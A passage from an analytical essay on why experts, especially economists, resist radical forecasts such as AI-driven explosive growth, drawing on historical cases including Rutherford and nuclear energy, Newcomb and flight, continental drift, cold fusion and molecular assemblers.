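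It is also unclear how far the result applies to economics. Life scientists tend to work in close-knit groups, and Azoulay and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have an easier time in fields where people work alone or in very small teams. If economists defer to their stars, a very low estimate from someone as eminent as Acemoglu could discourage others from publishing a higher one, though Aghion and Bunel published a figure ten times as large in the same year.

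### Suspicion of outsiders

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1942 that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. He recognized that they don't always do so, as Nautilus' *Gravity waves and neutrinos* points out. Barber tells a story about a paper that the physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted to the British Association. His name had come off it, and the committee rejected it as the work of a crank. After learning who had written it, the committee found that it had merit.

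In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists describe science in ways that exclude their rivals, which he called boundary-work. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England. Tyndall's rivals for authority were the Church, which held national days of prayer against cholera and cattle plague, and engineers, who had built railways and telegraphs without much help from scientists. He presented science as practical and based on observation when arguing against the Church, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers. Both descriptions were fair, but he chose whichever one excluded the rival he was facing.

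Gieryn argues that scientists can gain public trust, jobs and freedom from political interference by drawing a boundary between science and non-science. Economists have similar things to protect, and most people who forecast explosive growth work outside university economics departments, at foundations and AI companies or on blogs. An economist could easily dismiss their work as "not economics" without examining it.

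Still, scientists can be right to exclude a field even when doing so serves their own interests. Gieryn concludes in *Cultural Boundaries of Science* that no stable criteria separate science from everything else. The scientists who shut out phrenology and cold fusion, two of the cases he examines, were right to do so, though they also had careers to protect.

### What economics courses teach

In August 2025 Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about future AI. He defines AGI as a combination of chips, algorithms and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company or learning a new skill. He thinks economics courses mislead people about AGI in four ways.

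The first is the division of inputs into labor and capital. Economists expect capital to need someone to operate it, so having more of it usually makes workers more valuable. They expect labor to manage itself, switch occupations and start businesses. AGI would be capital in the sense that people build and own it, but it would behave like labor. An economist who classes it as capital may therefore assume without noticing that it will raise wages as tractors did.

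Several economists replied in the comments, and some agreed. Jakub Growiec, a growth theorist, prefers to divide production into physical work and information processing, whether a person or a machine does it. Another commenter said that economists' existing concept of human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge, suits AGI better than either of the usual categories. Not all economists make the mistake. Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes criticizes, has written that AI is like a mix of increases in labor, capital and productivity.

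Byrnes's second complaint is that economics students learn to look for an equilibrium, the price at which supply matches demand. He argues that the market for AGI would never reach one. A larger workforce finds new things to do, so extra workers need not drive down wages, and most products get cheaper to make as firms make more of them. If both were true of AGI, its work would stay valuable while its cost kept falling, and firms would always want more. One commenter answered that a market can balance at every moment while prices and quantities change over time, and that shortages of chips or electricity could push costs back up. Economists also have models of this kind of feedback, such as the AK model, so their theory allows for the possibility even if they overlook it.

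Byrnes also objects to GDP as a measure of change, because very cheap new technology may add little to GDP even if it transforms daily life. A commenter replied that AGI would have to transform many industries to transform the world, and that real GDP would then show it. But Moll and Imas expect slow growth partly because people may spend little on automated goods. If they are right, an economist could correctly forecast 4% growth and still be badly wrong about how much the world will change.

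The last complaint, which Byrnes considers the most important, is that economics courses concentrate on mutually beneficial trade and neglect the option of taking what you want by force. Byrnes thinks students therefore stop asking who would hold power in a world with AGI. Jan Kulveit similarly criticizes economic models that take property rights for granted. One reply was that economists leave out AI coups because they don't expect AI to be capable of them or inclined to attempt them, which is skepticism about AI's capabilities and has little to do with economics courses.

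Byrnes bases all this on conversations with economists and on their public writing. Testing it would require comparing people's views on AI before and after they study economics. Growiec and at least one other economist recognized their colleagues in the description. But another commenter noted that doubt about superintelligence is the mainstream view almost everywhere in academia, and Byrnes agrees that many computer scientists and neuroscientists are just as mistaken. Economics courses are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of this doubt.

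Byrnes gave a narrower and more convincing version of the argument in the comments. Economists know from long study that certain things never happen in real economies, and AGI would make some of them happen. They conclude that AGI must be a confused idea, when they could equally conclude that the old patterns would no longer hold.

### What journals will publish

Some economists say that colleagues who take AGI seriously have trouble publishing. The best account is Growiec's *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*. He and Klaus Prettner wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, which examines how AI could affect growth and human survival. Conference audiences received it well, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. One rejection came from *Futures*, a journal about the study of the future, whose editors said the topic was outside its scope. When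 a journal finally sent the paper to referees, they objected that its probabilities of extinction were subjective and lacked empirical support.

Growiec answers that nobody can measure how often superhuman AI wipes out humanity. He thinks journals' preference for empirical work is sensible in most fields but fails here, because by the time economists have data on one AI system, people are already using a much better one. In a separate comment, he adds that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and that small modifications of established models are much easier to publish. A young economist who needs publications to get tenure would have good reason to choose the small modification.

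This testimony comes from an author whose paper had been rejected by journals, which reject most submissions. Without rejection rates for comparable papers on other subjects, we can't tell how much the topic contributed. An economics journal did publish Growiec's *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (2024), and a commenter on his complaint reports getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections. Still, the testimony is a good reason not to treat the small number of published papers as a measure of what economists believe.

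### Two centuries of false alarms

Many economists also dismiss the claim that AI will take everyone's job as an old fallacy. *How Econ 101 makes us blinder on trade morals jobs with AI*, written by an economics teacher, describes this reaction. For 200 years people warned that machines would leave workers with nothing to do, most famously in the automation debate of the 1960s, and economists kept answering that new jobs would appear. The economists were largely right. About 85% of people once farmed, and their descendants found other work after tractors arrived.

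The author thinks the historical record is misleading because earlier machines extended what a worker could do, while AGI would replace the worker's brain. The good outcome of past automation may also have depended on people's tastes. If rising incomes had made people want only more wheat and steak, a few machines and workers could have met the demand, and everyone else might have become poor.

Economists' habit of rejecting alarms about jobs explains their doubts about mass unemployment better than their doubts about explosive growth. When they dismissed fears for jobs, they argued that machines would make society much richer. A forecast of 30% growth is an extreme version of the same argument, so the habit should, if anything, make economists more open to such a forecast. Their skepticism about explosive growth probably comes more from the long record of steady growth in the richest countries.

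### Resistance as a cheap filter

Resistance can be useful, although all of these explanations treat it as a failure. Experts receive far more radical claims than they could examine, and most of the claims are false. Suppose 1,000 claims reach a field, 10 are true, and checking one properly takes an expert a month. Checking them all would take 83 years. Suppose instead that experts first make a quick judgment, rejecting 98% of the false claims and half of the true ones. About 25 claims remain, which take two years to check, and one in five of them is true. The quick judgment has saved 81 years of work, but the field has wrongly rejected five true claims.

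Those five ideas may not be lost for good, because their supporters can come back with better evidence. Glänzel reports in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* that most scientists can name an important discovery that their predecessors ignored, such as Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, but that such cases are rare. This is some evidence that the filter works, although the count would miss any good idea that nobody ever rediscovered. Famous cases like Mendel's make the filter look worse than it is, because people forget the many ignored scientists who were wrong.

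Experts can also have good reason to reject outsiders more readily than colleagues. *How Econ 101 makes us blinder on trade morals jobs with AI*, itself critical of the economics profession, says that engineers and philosophers produce strange economics when they stray into the subject. Azoulay and colleagues also see possible benefits in gatekeeping. Shared assumptions may help a new field build on its results, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

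The referees who rejected Growiec's paper had a point, because his defense of it would work for any catastrophe someone can imagine. He replies that his conclusion doesn't depend on any particular probability, since even a very small chance of extinction would justify spending more on prevention. A journal that accepted this argument without asking for evidence of the probability would have no grounds for rejecting the same argument about another catastrophe.

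A discipline's skepticism toward radical claims works less well as a filter for forecasts than for discoveries. A chemist whose paper is rejected can run the experiment again, but someone who predicts an upheaval in 2035 may have no decisive evidence until 2035, when it is too late to prepare.

### The forecasters' own biases

People who make radical forecasts also have biases, some of them financial. AI companies need investors to believe that AI will be enormously valuable. Independent forecasters often depend on a few foundations that already consider advanced AI important, which can discourage criticism. In *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, Kemp's co-author describes showing a critical paper to people in the community that studies such risks. Many gave careful and helpful comments, but others tried to stop its publication, largely because they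 feared it would offend important funders. Like Growiec's testimony, this account comes from one side of a dispute, and the two complaints are very similar.

Self-selection could make AI forecasters agree with one another even if money played no part. Suppose 100,000 people hear the case for explosive growth and 5% find it convincing. If one in five believers and one in a thousand of the others go to work on AI forecasting, the field will have 1,000 believers and 95 skeptics. More than 90% of its members will accept an argument that 95% of the people who heard it found unconvincing. Agreement among AI forecasters is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Economists also self-select, but few students choose economics because of their views on AI.

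Forecasters may also generalize from their own work. Many write software or do research at a computer, the kinds of work where AI has improved fastest, so they see more dramatic change than a nurse or a roofer does. But software is a very small part of the economy. Byrnes makes a similar point about experts in general, saying that economists tend to treat AGI as one more case of automation, people who work on language models treat it as a bigger language model, and soldiers treat it as a weapon.

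### Why motives do not settle the question

These explanations do not show who is right. Economists may doubt explosive growth because of their training, and forecasters may believe in it because of their funders, but either group could still be correct. C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for the mistake of explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. Byrnes applies the word to his own argument, and concedes that he may have misread some economists and that the matter is probably not worth much dispute.

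Biases matter when someone offers an opinion without reasons. If an economist says only that explosive growth is absurd, or an AI executive says only that it is coming, the listener can judge the claim only by the speaker's reliability, which training, incentives and selection all affect. Once the speaker gives an argument, other people can check it. Acemoglu assumed that 23% of the tasks AI could affect would be worth automating within ten years. That number may be about right or far too low, and we can't determine which from Acemoglu's education or reputation.

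## When were experts wrong to dismiss a radical forecast?

Leading physicists dismissed nuclear energy, a famous astronomer dismissed the airplane, and most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. They were all wrong, but most gave reasons, so we can check where their reasoning failed.

Two of these cases, nuclear energy and flight, have become standard examples in arguments about AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), use them to argue that experts can miss a technology that is only a few years away. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, largely accepts their conclusion but argues that the famous quotations are weaker evidence than they look.

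### Nuclear energy

By 1933 physicists had known for three decades that atoms hold an enormous amount of energy. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and newspapers began to promise boundless energy. Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, responded in a speech on September 11, 1933, that anyone who looked to such experiments for power was talking "moonshine".

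Reports of Rutherford's exact words differ. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how people reacted to the discovery, quote a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has no such limit. In a biography quoted in the notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), Rutherford says that physicists were unlikely ever to get commercially valuable energy from the atom. The first version is about the technology of 1933, while the last is a forecast.

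Rutherford had good grounds for the first version. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried 500,000 electron volts, the experiment used about 3 million times as much energy as it released. To break even, one proton in 34 would have had to split a nucleus. Nobody ever built a power plant by aiming the particles better, although Ernest Lawrence, who had invented a rival particle accelerator, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship".

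Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London, and it bothered him. He recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realized that some element might release two neutrons each time it absorbed one. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. In a large enough lump of such an element, one split nucleus would lead to two more, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, about a trillion trillion nuclei would be splitting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's calculation does not apply to such a chain reaction, because the experimenter supplies only the first neutron and the reaction produces the rest.

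Ord writes that Szilard had this idea the next morning, but Szilard's own account gives no date. Badash and colleagues report that Szilard first took Rutherford a scheme for a chain reaction using charged particles, and that Rutherford threw him out of the office. They think this may have turned Szilard's attention to neutrons, which would mean he had the idea later.

Szilard also had not found an element that could sustain a chain reaction. His 1934 patent application mentioned uranium and thorium as unstable elements, but he favored beryllium, which looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He then tried indium, which failed too. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch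 worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission.

*Failures in technology forecasting* argues that Rutherford's error is less surprising than it seems, because his remark provoked Szilard's idea of a neutron chain reaction, which proved him wrong. But nuclear energy would probably have arrived at about the same time if Szilard had never read the remark. His idea did not lead Hahn and Strassmann to discover fission; they were trying to identify the products of a reaction, not to release energy. John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia University, wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering a neutron chain reaction for several years.

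The historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford played down nuclear energy on purpose to delay a terrible weapon, according to the summary in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). But in a public lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them cheaply. He would probably not have said this in public if he had been hiding the route to a bomb.

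Ord is right that Rutherford, the world's leading authority, publicly discouraged an idea that worked nine years later. But Rutherford was correct about the method he was discussing, and within three years he had identified the particle that would make another method work. Niels Bohr did worse, saying in 1936 that useful nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau did best. He said in 1934 that getting nuclear energy by using charged particles looked like science fiction, but that everything would change if someone found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons.

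### Fermi's 10%

In early 1939, just after the discovery of fission, Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions so that Germany would not learn of them. The physicist Isidor Rabi passed this on to Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

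Yudkowsky describes Fermi's view as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, asks what physical argument Fermi could have had. He had a fairly good one, because nobody had yet observed uranium releasing neutrons when it split. A chain reaction also needs enough neutrons for each split to cause at least one more, even after some escape or are absorbed by other atoms.

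The evidence came within weeks. In March 1939, Fermi and Szilard separately found that uranium released about two neutrons for every one it absorbed, according to the US government history from OSTI. A French team found the same. The essay says that Fermi remained a skeptic almost until the first reactor ran. His work gives some reason to doubt this, because his team built dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite before one sustained a chain reaction in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

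The reply is mostly right about this quotation. Someone who had said 90% would have given the outcome only nine times the probability Fermi did, and a single event can't show whether things he called 10% likely happened about one time in ten. His clearer mistake was to call 10% "remote", because anyone who heard only that word would have seen no reason to prepare. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power was fifty years away, but he says he has lost the citation, so this story shouldn't count as evidence.

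Yudkowsky claims more broadly that outsiders get no clear warning, and points out that most people learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Press coverage from 1939, six years before Hiroshima, partly contradicts him. *Science News Letter* connected fission with explosives in February, and in the spring a *New York Times* reporter told readers that a tiny amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could wipe out New York City. But in December 1938, four years before the reactor, there was so little sign of a breakthrough that even Szilard had given up.

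Physicists still disagreed about whether anyone could build a bomb. Bohr said in April 1939 that separating enough uranium-235 would take the entire efforts of a country. A year later Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium-235, where earlier estimates had run to tons. Their result revived faltering British and American projects.

### Powered flight

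The astronomer Simon Newcomb published his best-known attack on flying machines on October 22, 1903, shortly after Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had failed to launch one from a houseboat. Eight weeks later Orville and Wilbur Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina.

Newcomb's most serious argument was that flight gets harder as a machine gets larger. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of his article, explains that a machine's weight grows with the cube of its dimensions. Doubling every length in a small model that flies makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area. Each square foot of wing then has to hold up twice as much weight.

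This arithmetic is correct, but lift also depends on speed:

lift = ½ × *ρ* × *v*² × *S* × *C*

Here *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* is the speed, *S* is the area of the wings, and *C* depends on their shape and angle. To lift eight times the weight with four times the wing area, *v*² has to double, so the larger machine must fly about 1.4 times as fast. If drag grows in proportion to weight, this takes about 11 times the power from an engine that weighs eight times as much. Newcomb had found a real constraint, since a large airplane needs more power per pound of engine than a small one of the same design. But he had not shown that a machine big enough to carry a person would be too large to fly, and engines were quickly getting lighter.

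He also thought an airplane could never land safely. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he imagined a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second, held up by speed alone, who "falls a dead mass" as soon as he stops. The Wrights' machine was much slower. Orville's telegram, quoted in *The Achievement of Flight*, gives an average speed through the air of 31 miles per hour, or about 45 feet per second. Flying into a 21-mile-per-hour wind, they crossed the ground at only about 10 miles per hour.

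Newcomb mentioned the solution but rejected it. A pilot who tilts the wings upward near the ground gets more lift at low speed, so the machine can slow down before touching down. Newcomb objected that tilting increases air resistance, but a pilot who is landing wants more resistance. He could have checked his objection against the experience of the German engineer Otto Lilienthal, who had made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s before dying in a crash.

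Newcomb hedged more than his reputation suggests. He asked whether flight might be one of the problems with which "men can never cope", but in the next sentence, which Today in Science History also quotes, he denied that this conclusion necessarily followed. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, he made flight depend on new scientific discoveries. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his boldest claim, that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. The Wrights did this with spruce, cotton cloth and a gasoline engine. They had learned how to balance and steer and had measured how wings behave, but they needed no new material or force.

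Lord Kelvin, perhaps the most famous physicist of the time, wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning, in the wording given by the quotation site Quotewise. He was replying to Baden Baden-Powell, who was trying to rebuild Britain's Aeronautical Society, and his letter offered no calculation. People also often quote Kelvin as saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but a contributor to *The Wright Flyer*, a message-board discussion, found that only the letter had a stated source among his supposed remarks on flight. The LessWrong reply is therefore right to distrust lists of foolish predictions, although Ord is right that eminent scientists doubted flight.

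Ord and Yudkowsky also cite Wilbur Wright, who said in a 1908 speech that in 1901 he had told Orville men would not fly for fifty years. The reply suggests that he may have invented the story, misremembered it, or spoken out of frustration. Frustration seems most likely, because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced far less lift than published tables predicted. In a later legal deposition, Wilbur said he had predicted that men would fly someday but not in the brothers' lifetime, and Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. Wilbur was clearly discouraged, and since the accounts give such different time spans, he seems to have been expressing that mood more than making an estimate.

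His doubt didn't last. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 wing shapes and found that the standard figure for air pressure was too high. Their 1902 glider, designed from the new measurements, flew well. The Wrights flew 24 miles in Ohio in 1905 before a handful of witnesses, but many Europeans remained doubtful until Wilbur flew in front of crowds in France in 1908.

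### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had been moving apart ever since. This was mainly a claim about the past, but he also predicted that surveyors would find the continents still moving. Geologists took about fifty years to accept his theory.

Wegener had several kinds of evidence that the continents had once been joined. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and rock formations that stop at one coast continue on the other. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could not have swum the Atlantic, are found in both Brazil and southern Africa. Ancient glaciers left marks in India, Africa, South America and Australia, which would make sense if these lands had once lain together near the South Pole. Most geologists explained the fossils with land bridges that had since sunk.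 Wegener answered that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge could not have sunk into it.

The weakest part of Wegener's theory was its explanation of why continents move. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushed them toward the equator and that the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon dragged them west. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak, and argued that continents could not plow through the solid rock of the ocean floor. Wegener also relied on bad measurements, which showed Greenland moving away from Europe at up to about 30 meters a year, when the true figure is a few centimeters.

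Jeffreys was right about Wegener's forces and that continents do not plow through the ocean floor. But in the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism, in which heat from radioactivity keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating, and this carries the continents along. Holmes had no direct evidence for these currents, but Jeffreys's calculation about tides did not count against them.

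Geologists' views on continental drift depended partly on where they worked. Alexander du Toit, who knew South Africa's rocks in detail, traveled to South America in 1923 to compare them with the rocks there, and became one of Wegener's strongest supporters. Several prominent Europeans were sympathetic. American geologists were the most hostile, and few of them had seen the evidence in the Southern Hemisphere.

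The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the missing mechanism cannot fully explain this hostility, because geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on what caused them. In her account, American geologists objected to Wegener's way of working. They had learned to weigh several hypotheses against one another, and Wegener seemed to have started with one and looked for support. Drift also conflicted with the model of the crust that American surveyors used. Both objections rested on shared assumptions of the kind Kuhn described, although it is sensible to distrust a theorist who collects only favorable evidence.

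New evidence came from magnetism. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, which shows roughly how far they were from the pole. In the 1950s British groups used such rocks to trace where the magnetic pole seemed to have been over time. Rocks from Europe and North America gave different paths, but the paths matched if the Atlantic had once been closed. Patrick Blackett, who had told Szilard in the 1930s that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, led one of the groups.

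The decisive evidence came from the ocean floor. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed a test. The Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, so a spreading floor should record the reversals as magnetic stripes, with the same pattern on both sides of the ridge. The field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, so if the floor moves 2 centimeters a year away from the ridge, the newest stripe should be about 16 kilometers wide on each side. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

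Measurements from the South Pacific published in 1966 showed that the magnetic stripes on the two sides of a ridge matched almost perfectly, and that their widths agreed with the dates of reversals found in rocks on land. Studies of earthquakes soon supported the theory too. Jeffreys never changed his mind, but most geologists did within a few years. They still disagreed about what drives the movement, so even then they were not persuaded by an agreed mechanism.

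### What the cases share

The critics' calculations were mostly sound, but they concluded more than the calculations showed. Rutherford showed that one way of getting energy from atoms would fail, and Jeffreys showed that two forces could not move a continent. Neither result ruled out another mechanism. Fermi was more careful. He knew that a necessary measurement was missing, gave a probability, and went to make the measurement. Newcomb made the worst mistake of the four because he treated the limits of the machines he could imagine as limits of nature.

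To show that something is impossible, a critic needs a principle that rules out every mechanism, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. None of these critics had one, and there was already evidence against them. Radium gave off heat year after year, birds and gliders flew, and the same fossils lay on both sides of the Atlantic. But the believers couldn't predict any better than the critics when the missing mechanism would be found. Szilard, for example, was right about chain reactions but gave up on them in the same month that chemists found the element he needed.

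These cases are famous because the critics lost, so we can't use them to estimate how often critics lose. They do suggest reading Acemoglu's estimate like Rutherford's calculation, as a result about one kind of technology. But people who expect explosive growth have no precedent like the birds that Newcomb's contemporaries could watch, since nobody has seen a large economy grow by 30% a year for long.

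## When were experts right to dismiss one?

Experts have also rejected radical claims and been right. Physicists dismissed cold fusion within months of its announcement in 1989, and nobody has made it work since. Chemists doubted that anyone could build molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would make almost anything with atomic precision. Decades later nobody has built one, although the chemists never proved such machines impossible. Whether medicine could soon reverse aging is still disputed.

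### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had produced fusion in a glass jar. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction. Nuclei repel one another, so this normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Physics Today (1989) estimated that governments had spent three decades and perhaps $10 billion on controlled fusion without getting any useful energy. Fleischmann and Pons had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode, and the jar gave off more heat than they thought chemistry could explain.

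Laboratories around the world began trying to repeat the experiment within hours, and the US Energy Department asked a panel of scientists to assess the claim. The panel's report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), explains why physicists were doubtful. Palladium absorbs a great deal of deuterium, but the nuclei stay at least 0.17 nanometers apart in the metal, more than twice as far as in a molecule of deuterium gas. Even in the gas, a mass of deuterium equal to the Sun's would produce about one fusion a year.

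The heat also came without the products expected from fusion. Two deuterium nuclei release about 3.65 million electron volts on average when they fuse, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second. About half of these should release a neutron, enough radiation to kill a person standing beside the jar within hours. Pons and Fleischmann reported a billion times fewer neutrons than fusion would have released in producing their heat.

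Some supporters suggested that the metal absorbed the energy as vibrations, so no radiation escaped. But fusion would still have to produce helium or tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and nobody had found nearly enough of either. Their absence was evidence against deuterium fusion by any mechanism, which made the case against cold fusion stronger than Rutherford's case against nuclear energy.

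Failed replications alone would have been less convincing. Among groups with published or submitted results, 5 reported excess heat and 13 found none. Including the internal reports and private messages the panel received, the totals were 16 and 26. The panel had to ask why so many competent chemists were measuring excess heat.

One likely source of error was the open cell, which most of the groups reporting heat had used. Some of the electricity in such a cell splits the heavy water into gases, and experimenters assumed that all of the gas escaped with its energy. Suppose a cell draws 5 watts, of which 1.5 should leave with the gas and 3.5 should become heat. If a third of the gas recombines inside the cell, the heat rises to 4 watts, and the experimenter records an excess equal to 10% of the input. Apart from Pons and Fleischmann, all the groups with published or submitted positive results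 reported excesses between 2% and 30%. The panel did not show that recombination explained each result, and it admitted that measurement error alone could not explain a few sudden bursts of heat.

The panel found no convincing evidence of a nuclear process and advised against a special research program, but it supported modest funding for careful experiments. It declined to say that every claim had been disproved, because supporters could always answer that a failed experiment had missed some unknown condition. The Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research* described a draft with the same verdict in July 1989, less than four months after the announcement.

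*Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) points out that the panel reasoned from what physicists knew about hot fusion. Supporters later argued that cold fusion was a different process, which produced ordinary helium and heat but almost no radiation. They persuaded the government to look again, and the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarizes the opinions of 18 reviewers. The supporters' own document reported helium in only 5 of 16 cells that had produced excess heat, usually at levels barely above the background, and some reviewers suspected that the helium had leaked in from the air. The reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions, two-thirds found it inconclusive and only one reviewer found it convincing.

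Most reviewers also noted that nobody could repeat the effects reliably and that the effects had not grown in more than a decade of work. Both are bad signs because experimenters usually learn to make a real effect larger and steadier. Steven Koonin, a physicist who had served on the 1989 panel, told Physics Today (2004) that "nobody is smart enough to say it is absolutely impossible", but that a claim of such an effect needed a very high standard of proof.

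The most expensive recent check began in 2015, when Google gave about 30 researchers $10 million to find out whether scientists had given up on cold fusion too early. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, reported no evidence of the effect. They found no excess heat in 420 samples of nickel powder, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), and no extra tritium in a separate experiment. However, supporters say that fusion starts when palladium holds at least 0.875 deuterium atoms for each atom of metal, and the team passed that level only twice in several dozen attempts, so the search left a gap.

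Some of the same researchers later found a real connection between electrochemistry and fusion. They fired deuterium ions into palladium, a known way to cause fusion, and then used an electrochemical cell to load more deuterium from the other side. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) reports that the electrochemical loading raised the fusion rate by 15%. But the apparatus produces less than a ten-billionth of the energy it uses, and the ions still have to arrive at high speed, whereas Pons and Fleischmann had claimed fusion without any beam.

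### Molecular assemblers

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond, and could build more assemblers this way. In Drexler's vision, as MIT Technology Review describes it, nanotechnology would cure illness and end poverty and pollution, but could also produce weapons of mass destruction.

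The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit into the available space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

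Drexler answered in an open letter, which *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) printed with three further letters between the two men. He said no proposed assembler had such fingers or needed them. Living cells already contain enzymes and ribosomes, molecular machines that help other molecules react without gripping each atom.

Smalley asked what would do this work in an assembler. Enzymes and ribosomes need water, and living things cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. An assembler that worked without water would need chemistry that nobody had developed. Drexler replied that a dry factory could carry molecules on conveyors and press them together at chosen points, up to a million times a second, while keeping them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and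 that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

Drexler was right about the fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design Drexler had not proposed. But the length of Smalley's list mattered far more, and neither man could settle it. Drexler had published detailed calculations in 1992 but had no working device, and Smalley was relying on his experience of how reactions go wrong, without a proof that covered every possible reaction. Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow.

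In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what reactions molecular manufacturing systems would manage, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, responded in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. It welcomed the committee's call for experiments to test the key principles and noted that the committee described the existing theoretical work as "visionary engineering analysis".

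Researchers have since built devices that do small parts of what Drexler described. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in a set order. It takes hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds several a second. It also works in liquid, as Smalley thought such a machine would have to. Physicists have also placed single atoms on dry surfaces with the tip of a scanning microscope, which is closer to Drexler's plan but extremely slow. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler that copies itself, or a factory that uses this method to make objects large enough to see.

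In 2003, a government deciding whether to prepare for assemblers to arrive within twenty years would have done well to accept Smalley's conclusion, even though his first argument for it was bad. His stronger claim, that no such machine can ever exist, is still unproven.

### Reversing aging

In the early 2000s Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher who had trained in computer science, argued that aging consists of seven kinds of damage and that medicine could learn to repair all of them. He argued that people who were repaired often enough would stay young indefinitely. He thought this might take about 25 years with enough funding, and called the program Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS.

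Twenty-eight scientists, most of them specialists in aging, published a reply to de Grey in *EMBO Reports* in 2005. They pointed out that none of his proposed therapies had yet lengthened the life of any organism, and wrote that the idea of turning old people into young ones within our lifetime "commands no respect at all" among informed scientists.

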